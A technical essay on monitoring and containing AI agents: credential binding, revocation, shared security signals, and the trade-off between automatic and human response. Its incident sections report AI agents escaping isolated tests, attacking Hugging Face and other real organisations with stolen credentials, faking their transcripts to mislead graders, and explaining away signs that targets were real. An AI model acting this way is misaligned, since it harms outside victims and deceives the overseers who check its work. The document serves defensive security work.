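Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. Customers connect it to services such as Salesforce, where they keep records of their own clients, and it uses OAuth tokens to access them. The Hacker News (2025) reported that thieves stole Drift's access tokens and its refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the thieves used the tokens from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August to enter the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers and export large volumes of data. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

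The thieves used Drift's own credentials, so their calls to Salesforce looked like those of a familiar integration with valid permissions. The bulk exports were unusual, assuming that a chat agent normally looks up a few records at a time. Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and cut every connection between Drift and Salesforce the next day, according to the security company Field Effect. The cutoff came 12 days after the first known theft. Finding out how far the thieves had got took longer. Wiz, another security company, dates their access to a small number of Google mailboxes to 9 August, but Google did not confirm the theft of the tokens used for that access until 28 August.

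If the tokens had been bound to certificates, the API would probably have rejected the thieves' requests, unless the thieves could also have copied the private key from wherever they found the tokens. Shorter token lifetimes would probably have made little difference, since refresh tokens are used to replace expired access tokens.

Salesloft was badly placed to notice the attack, because a thief with a token can call Salesforce directly and Salesloft's logs may contain none of those calls. Salesforce and its customers had the useful records. Each customer could see one unusual export, while Salesforce could in principle see one integration exporting data from hundreds of accounts within days. Comparing each account's exports with its own history would probably have raised an alarm, but comparing the accounts with each other might not have, because so many were under attack at once.

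### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with safeguards reduced so that it could measure their full ability. Each agent was meant to work alone and without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI thinks these unsolved tasks were a large part of why agents looked for other ways to pass.

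*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then found each other on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored, although Hugging Face had assumed that they wanted the solutions. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

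The agents called APIs first as an OpenAI workload, then as Hugging Face users and finally as Hugging Face itself. OpenAI had given them a shared credential for a server that supplies software packages, and in May they used it to leave one another notes there, which required no break-in. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Once inside Hugging Face's systems, the agents collected credentials belonging to the company's own production systems.

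The agents' behaviour was far outside any sensible baseline. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them fell on 11 July, an average of more than five a minute.

The two companies' accounts fit together like this:

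| Date (2026) | Whose systems | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | A monitoring tool reports network scanning. Staff trace it to the test, and the on-call responders advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI | A second alert follows an outage. Staff find a compromised server, take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI | Cybersecurity tests resume |
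| 11 July | Hugging Face | Agents first reach production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | Staff cut network access, and the recorded activity ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The company discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI | A monitoring tool reports unusual identity-related API calls |
| 20 July | Both | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among its evidence, and the companies connect the two investigations |

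Hugging Face, the target, took a little over two days to detect the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an anomaly detector that uses a language model to sort its alerts, so the kind of monitor described earlier has caught a real attack. Hugging Face could have caught it sooner. On noze's reading of the timeline, several security systems produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them into one urgent alarm. The intruders also did most of their work over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day.

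OpenAI, which owned the agents, took nine days to discover the attack after the first entry to Hugging Face's production systems, although it had far more information to work with. On 19 July, a tool detected machine identities making API calls they didn't normally make, a textbook example of behavioural monitoring. But those calls were part of a later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Investigators found the Hugging Face attack only by tracing the activity back from that alert, six days after the attack had ended.

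The two earlier alerts are more troubling because both were correct. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response. The responders had a true alarm and found an innocent explanation for it, a kind of failure that detection rates and precision don't measure. The explanation was reasonable, since an agent taking a hacking test will naturally scan a network. A baseline for such an agent has to allow behaviour that would be alarming in the invoice agent.

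### Would certificates have kept the agents out?

Mutual TLS probably would not have stopped the agents inside OpenAI from leaving notes on the server, because they had permission to use it. Giving each agent its own certificate, instead of the shared credential, would have made it easier to tell which agent had left which note. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents had a new message board running on the same service.

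The 14 tokens exposed at Hugging Face would probably have been useless if each had been tied to its owner's private key. But Hugging Face serves the public, and most of its users would not put up with managing a certificate. Once the agents could run code on its servers, mTLS would probably have achieved little there, because they could use the servers' own identities. Tying credentials to private keys might still have blocked some of the agents' use of stolen credentials from other machines.

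Outside commentators also emphasise credentials. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that once the agents could run code, they advanced mainly by using exposed service credentials. It recommends minimal permissions, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine identities. noze goes further and says the defences failed because of identities, not code. That seems half right. The agents needed previously unknown software flaws to get out of OpenAI's environment, and certificates don't fix those. But the damage grew sharply when the agents benefited from a familiar kind of permissions failure. They obtained a single credential that, through a configuration error, had administrator rights over several of Hugging Face's clusters.

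OpenAI says the monitoring system it has now deployed, which reads the models' written reasoning as well as their tool calls, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may well be right, but OpenAI made it in hindsight, knowing exactly what the attack looked like. A page also helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule might have mattered more on 27 June than a better detector.

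The incident also bears on which records a monitor can trust. Many of the agents wanted to disguise their own transcripts because they believed an automated scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, where the transcript showed one command and the agent had run another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. Either way, the false entries are a practical reason to check an agent's account of its actions against records made at the API.

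Hugging Face's investigators wanted to use language models to read the attackers' log, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the log was full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. A company that plans to use a language model as a monitor should test beforehand whether the model will process logs of a real attack.

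### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to look for similar cases in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 test runs. In each of the three tests where incidents occurred, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, left it connected.

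In six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In four of the six, models attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, the model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. In the last, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application.

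The targets had not issued credentials to any of these agents. The agents got in through weak passwords and endpoints that required no authentication, and collected other people's credentials along the way. A server that required a client certificate issued by its own company's CA would probably have refused them during the handshake, before they could try a password. That inference applies to internal databases and administration pages, but not to public websites or to the malicious package, which the victims' own systems fetched.

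Anthropic started its review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the following day and sent notices on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for around three months. The two organisations Anthropic could reach had not detected anything.

Six harmful runs in 141,006 gives a rare real-life base rate of about one in 23,500. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would have produced about 1,410 false alarms and at most six true ones. But no anomaly score was needed here, because the environment should have had no internet access apart from a connection to the model, and a simple written rule could treat any other outside connection as an alarm. Such a rule would probably have exposed the open path in April. Anthropic says that checking the access routes beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

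Anthropic had been monitoring some high-risk tests in real time, but for the rest it mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If there are six bad runs, a random 1% sample has about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has about a 47% chance.

The same follow-up, published on 31 August, describes a new classifier that can block an attempt to leave a test environment before the call runs. According to the follow-up, Anthropic also now requires its internal services to verify each other's identity. mTLS does this, though Anthropic doesn't name its method. Most of that work came before July, and the identity checks would presumably have made no difference to these incidents, because the models went from a partner's environment to strangers' systems.

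Anthropic also changed its explanation of the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. By the end of August it blamed both, and named two faults in the models: they had explained away evidence that the targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later view is more convincing, because in the four runs against the first company the model recognised that the system was real and carried on. The newest of the three models did stop. The follow-up also refers to an incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that had deliberately given it access. A rule against outside connections is no use in such a test, so the monitor has to judge what the agent does with its access.

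### The owner's view and the target's

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access was discovered in August and reported to the Australian government in September. A government that relies on an agent's owner to report such access can wait months to learn of it.

An agent's owner has most of what a monitor needs. The owner knows the agent's task, which destinations the task requires and which model is running, and can keep every trace. The target sees only one side of a few connections. Suppose a doctored invoice got the invoice agent to start guessing passwords on a supplier's website. The supplier would see some failed logins from an unfamiliar address, which is routine for a public website. The owner would see an agent that had only ever called three internal APIs contact an unfamiliar website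 straight after reading an invoice, and could recognise this as abnormal from the first call.

Stolen credentials make an attack harder for the target to detect, because the caller looks familiar. Salesforce saw calls that appeared to come from Drift, and Hugging Face saw calls that appeared to come from its own users and servers. An API that serves a known set of callers can require a certificate from each one and reject everyone else without judging their behaviour. This is easy for the invoice agent's payments API, but for Hugging Face or Medicare it is realistic only for the parts that the public never uses.

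Drift is the exception to the owner's advantage, since the thieves could call Salesforce without going through Salesloft.

Most of the cases involved several failures at once:

| Case | Authentication | Permission | Containment | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Yes: stolen tokens worked for the thieves | Probably: the tokens allowed bulk exports | No: the agent itself went nowhere | Yes: 12 days until Salesloft cut the connections |
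| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes: user tokens found in public worked for the agents | Yes: one credential could administer several clusters | Yes: agents left an isolated environment | Partly: Hugging Face took about two days, while OpenAI had early alerts and let the tests continue or resume |
| Anthropic's tests | Yes, at the targets: weak passwords and open endpoints | Unclear | Yes: the environment had an open path to the internet | Yes: around three months for the earliest incident, and two targets never noticed |
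| Medicare portal | One or the other: the agent reached files that were not public | One or the other | Probably: the agent went beyond what its task should have allowed | Yes: about two months until discovery |

The monitoring column makes monitoring look less effective than it is, because an attack that a monitor stops within a minute seldom leads to a public report. Published incidents therefore over-represent attacks that were caught late or missed. The authentication column has a similar bias, since nobody announces that an unknown client's handshake failed. But imperfect detectors alone can't explain delays this long. At OpenAI people explained away the alarms, and at Anthropic most of the transcripts went unread.

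## How is an agent stopped once its calls look wrong?

An operator who gets an alarm about the invoice agent can do anything from noting the alarm to shutting the agent down. The table lists nine responses, from mildest to most severe, with a signal that might justify each.

| Response | Effect on the invoice agent | Suitable signal |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | None | Weak: one slightly unusual score |
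| Alert a person | None until somebody acts | Weak: a first call to an unfamiliar endpoint |
| Require approval for the next sensitive call | Lookups continue, but the payment waits | Weak, with much at stake: a first payment to a new account |
| Slow the agent down | Work continues at, say, one call a second | Moderate: a sudden burst of calls |
| Narrow its permissions | It can read invoices but not pay them | Moderate: more payments than invoices |
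| Revoke its tokens | Calls that need a token fail, once the API learns of the revocation | Strong: the token turns up on an unfamiliar machine |
| Refuse to renew its certificate | It can't open new connections after the current certificate expires | Strong: the program fails attestation |
| Cut its connections | Calls in progress fail | Strong: a bulk export is under way |
| Stop the process | All its work ends | Strong: an intruder controls the program |

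How strong a signal has to be depends on what the response costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is correct, *H* the loss the response would prevent, and *C* the cost of responding to a false alarm. The response is worthwhile if

```
p × H > (1 − p) × C,   which means   p > C / (C + H)
```

Suppose the possible loss is one payment of £9,900. If holding that payment for approval costs £5 in staff time, the company should do it whenever *p* is above 0.05%. Stopping all twenty copies of the agent for an hour delays about 800 payments. If that delay costs £20,000, *p* has to be above 67% to justify the stop. The alarms in the earlier calculation are right just under 1% of the time, so they justify requests for approval but not shutdowns. The number of requests also has to be limited, because a clerk who gets a thousand a day will soon approve them without reading them.

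Approval is also awkward to add in the middle of a task. Kasselman and colleagues suggest the CIBA protocol, which can send a request to Priya's phone, but only the agent's side can start it. They admit that this doesn't suit cases where the need for approval arises mid-task. The payments API can work around this by refusing the payment until the agent's program returns with a token that records Priya's approval.

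More severe responses aren't always faster, and some responses do little on their own. If a server cuts the agent's connection without blocking its certificate, the agent can reconnect in a fraction of a second. Stopping the agent's process doesn't stop a thief who is using a copied key on another machine. Kubernetes also normally restarts a container that stops, and the restarted container passes attestation and gets a new certificate.

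### Why revocation is slow

A CA revokes a certificate by declaring it invalid before it expires. It can add the certificate's serial number to a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file that servers download. It can also answer queries about single certificates through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). According to AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP01 Implement strong authentication for agent identities*, these methods can cut off access within minutes.

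Revoking a certificate stops an agent only if the server checks for revocation. The same guidance lists turning on revocation checking as a separate step, which operators often skip because many TLS libraries leave it off by default. Without the check, a server will accept a revoked certificate until it expires. Even with it, the server may be using a list it downloaded yesterday. If the server can't reach the status service, it has to either accept a certificate it couldn't check or reject legitimate agents, and many operators choose to accept.

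Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to revocation. If the SPIRE server stops renewing the invoice agent's certificate, the current one expires within the hour, and nobody needs to check a revocation list. This is simple and reliable, but the agent could do a lot of damage before the certificate expires.

Access tokens have the same problem. An API that checks signed tokens without contacting the authorization server will accept a revoked token until it expires. The alternative is introspection, in which the API queries the authorization server to check whether a token is still active. This adds a round trip, and the API fails if the authorization server is down. Many APIs cache the result to make fewer queries, so a revoked token works until the cached result expires.

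An open connection can outlast all of these measures, because the server checks the certificate during the handshake, and revoking the certificate doesn't trigger another handshake. *Securing The Long Haul* (Rosomakho, 2025) gives the example of an employee who has lost her job but is still connected to the company's network.

Rosomakho and Reddy's IETF meeting slides, *TLS 1.3 Certificate Update*, list what operators can do about this. The easiest choice is to "authenticate only at the beginning and hope for the best". Operators can also make clients reconnect, which the slides call generally disruptive. Replacing the encryption keys on the open connection is not enough. *Extended Key Update for TLS* (IETF, 2026) explains that TLS 1.3 computes each new key from the previous one, so an intruder who has copied the current key can compute the next.

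*Certificate Update in TLS 1.3* (Rosomakho and Reddy, 2025) proposes a message that would let either side present a new certificate on an open connection. The new certificate would need the same subject, issuer and extensions as the old one. The proposal is meant for telecoms links and permanent tunnels between sites, where reconnecting interrupts a lot of traffic. It would do little for the invoice agent, which can reconnect in about 80 milliseconds if a round trip takes 40. A payments API can get most of the benefit without a new protocol by closing every connection after ten minutes.

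The server can also close a connection at once by sending a fatal alert. Rescorla specifies that both sides must then immediately stop using the connection, and the standard includes alerts for revoked certificates and denied access. The server should index connections by SPIFFE ID so that it can find the ones that belong to the agent. It should also reject the agent's session tickets, which would otherwise let the agent reconnect without presenting a certificate.

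Behind a gateway, the gateway has to do the cutting, because closing one of its connections to the payments API could interrupt many agents.

### Sending a warning to the API

The monitor can stop an agent faster by alerting the API that something is wrong. IT Brief UK reports that systems relying on another organisation's login service previously had no way to receive security updates after a user logged in, which could leave sessions exposed for days or weeks. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* reports that in September 2025 the foundation, which publishes standards for sharing logins between systems, approved final specifications to deal with this.

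*OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines how a transmitter, such as the company's monitor, sends these messages to a receiver, such as an API, over a stream that the two set up beforehand. The receiver can request messages about particular users, devices or programs. The transmitter either pushes each message to an address the receiver has specified or keeps it until the receiver collects it.

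The content of the messages comes from the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP). Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define several kinds of event, four of which correspond to responses in the table:

- `risk-level-change` reports that the risk has become low, medium or high, and can give a reason. The API could respond by asking for approval or slowing the agent down.
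- `token-claims-change` gives new values for the contents of a token, such as a shorter list of permissions.
- `credential-change` reports, among other things, that a certificate is no longer valid, and can identify it by issuer and serial number.
- `session-revoked` tells the API to treat the agent's sessions as over.

Suppose a doctored invoice gets the invoice agent to read every supplier record in turn. The monitor could send the suppliers API this message:

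```
{
  "iss": "https://monitor.example.com",
  "aud": "https://suppliers.example.com",
  "jti": "5d1f0c7e",
  "iat": 1791366794,
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "complex",
    "application": {
      "format": "uri",
      "uri": "spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent"
    }
  },
  "events": {
    "https://schemas.openid.net/secevent/caep/event-type/session-revoked": {
      "reason_admin": {"en": "Bulk read of supplier records"},
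      "event_timestamp": 1791366793
    }
  }
}
```

The message identifies the agent by its SPIFFE ID because an API that blocked only a certificate's serial number would accept the agent again after the certificate was renewed.

Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each company decide whether an API must enforce a message it receives or can treat it as information. The company also has to decide what counts as a session. If the suppliers API authenticates callers by their TLS connection, and it deletes the agent's login record but leaves that connection open, the agent can keep reading.

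AIMS, the model in the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, is stricter about how recipients respond to a warning. They should reduce the agent's access, for example by ending its sessions, discarding cached tokens or rechecking their policies. They must enforce a revocation "without undue delay" and stop using any cached token or decision that is no longer valid. But subscribing to warnings is optional, so an API can comply with AIMS without ever receiving one. The draft also doesn't define "undue delay", so the company should set its own limit in seconds and test it.

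Warnings can also fail to arrive. A working stream may be silent for weeks, just like a broken one, so Tulshibagwale and colleagues let the receiver request a test message. They also warn that an attacker might remove an agent from a stream to hide its activity. The transmitter may therefore keep sending messages about the agent for some time after its removal.

The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes how products from different makers should handle revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that break company policy, but products don't have to support all three. Its use cases don't include changes in risk level, which are the best fit when an agent's calls look suspicious but the evidence is inconclusive.

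### How many calls get through

Suppose the invoice agent reads supplier records at 20 a second and the monitor detects this after 60 seconds. By then it has made 1,200 calls. The total depends on how long it can continue:

```
calls = 20 × (seconds until detection + seconds until the block takes effect)
```

| What ends the agent's access | Time after detection | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| The API enforces a warning | 5 seconds | 1,300 |
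| The agent's token expires | 10 minutes | 13,200 |
| The agent's hour-long certificate expires | 60 minutes | 73,200 |

The last row assumes that the certificate was new when the monitor raised the alarm. If the certificate had half an hour left, the total would be 37,200. The row also assumes that the API closes the agent's connections when the certificate expires. If it doesn't, the agent can keep making calls over an open connection until something else breaks it.

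With the five-second warning, 1,200 of the 1,300 calls come before the alarm. Cutting the warning delay from five seconds to one would prevent 80 calls, while detecting the problem in 30 seconds instead of 60 would prevent 600, so a company with a working warning system gains more from faster detection. If the API collects warnings once a minute instead of having them pushed, that adds 30 seconds on average, or 600 calls.

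Slowing the agent down is effective. If the API limited it to one call a second as soon as the alarm went off, and a person took ten minutes to decide what to do, the agent would make 1,800 calls in total instead of 13,200. An agent that was working properly would be delayed but wouldn't lose any work.

The calculation suits data theft, where each call adds a little to the damage. When the fraud is a single payment, a response five seconds later is too late, so the payments API has to hold or refuse the payment before the money moves.

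### AWS's containment sequence

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* sets out a procedure that starts automatically when an anomaly is severe enough:

- Save a copy of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations for investigators.
- Attach a policy that denies everything to the agent's AWS role. The role itself remains, so investigators can examine it.
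- Announce that the agent is in quarantine, so that systems which depend on it can switch to a fallback.

The fallback uses a circuit breaker, logic that stops sending work to a failed component. For the invoice agent, the fallback could queue new invoices for the accounts staff. A person can also start or reverse the quarantine by hand. AWS recommends requiring more than one person to approve a reversal, and testing the procedure every quarter.

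AWS warns against two common shortcuts. One is requiring a person to start every quarantine, which may leave the agent running for hours. The other is stopping the process but leaving its credentials valid, which lets somebody restart the agent with the same identity and permissions.

The deny-all policy is a good choice because AWS checks a role's policies on every request, so the policy blocks temporary keys the agent already has, even if they haven't expired. But it covers only AWS services. If the payments API runs elsewhere and identifies the agent by its SPIFFE certificate, the policy doesn't affect payments, and the company has to send that API a separate warning. And if all twenty copies share a role, the policy stops every copy unless it is limited to one session.

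Copying the program's memory before blocking the agent protects the evidence but delays the block. If the copy takes 30 seconds, an agent making 20 calls a second makes another 600. Revoking the agent's credentials doesn't erase the memory, although it may cause pending operations to fail. When the damage is growing quickly, it is better to block the agent first and copy the memory straight afterwards, before anyone stops the process.

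### Automatic or human response?

People are too slow to contain a fast agent. Even with OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for showing that an alarm is false, the agent in the example would make 37,200 calls in total, as many as if the company had just waited for a certificate halfway through its lifetime to expire.

Automatic responses are fast, but they can stop legitimate work just as quickly. With a thousand false alarms a day, agents would be interrupted a thousand times and staff would spend most of their time restarting them. Requiring two people to approve each restart helps prevent hasty restarts, but it also means each false alarm takes more staff time to resolve. Companies should therefore automate responses that are easy to reverse, such as holding a payment or slowing an agent. They should reserve automatic shutdown for behaviour that normal work never produces, and let a person decide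 the cases in between.

Either kind of response can leave work half done. Suppose the invoice agent has just sent `POST /payments` when the server cuts its connection. The payment may have gone through, but the agent never receives the reply. When somebody restarts the agent, it may send the payment again, and the supplier gets paid twice.

The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the agent's program attaches to each payment and reuses if it resends that payment. If the payments API has already processed a payment with that key, it returns the earlier result and doesn't pay again. The program must save the key before it sends the payment, or the restarted agent won't have it.

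Some tasks change several systems, so stopping an agent partway can leave the records inconsistent. For example, it may have made a payment but not yet marked the invoice as paid. A gentler stop lets the agent finish its current task but gives it no new ones. This works well for a moderate alarm about an agent's general behaviour. If the current task is the attack, the company has to stop it partway and correct the records afterwards. The copy of pending operations in the AWS procedure helps the company make those corrections.

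An automatic shutdown also gives outsiders a way to stop the agent. Anyone who can send the company an invoice could include an obvious malicious instruction to try to trigger the monitor. This could work even if the model isn't fooled. If one emailed invoice stops all twenty copies at the end of the month, the company's payments stop too. The sender might also do this repeatedly, until the staff get tired of restarting the agent and turn down the monitor's sensitivity.

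To prevent this, the monitor should quarantine a suspicious invoice, and perhaps its sender, before acting against the agent. It should shut the agent down for what the agent has done, such as trying to pay an unapproved account, rather than for what it has read. This helps less if the attacker can get the model to attempt the forbidden call. If the API refuses the call anyway, the company can drop that task and keep the agent running.

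The company could also limit how many copies the monitor may stop without a person's approval, say three in an hour. This would prevent an outsider from shutting down the whole group, but it would also prevent the monitor from stopping all twenty copies by itself if a faulty model update had affected them. For copies over the limit, the monitor should still be able to suspend payments automatically while letting them read invoices and look up suppliers. The twenty copies together make about 13 payments a minute, so if a person responded within ten minutes, at most about 130 payments would be waiting.

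The warning channel needs protection because an intruder who could send false `session-revoked` messages could shut down every agent in the company without breaking into any of them. The APIs should therefore accept these messages only with a valid signature from the company's monitor, and the signing key should be stored where no agent can reach it.
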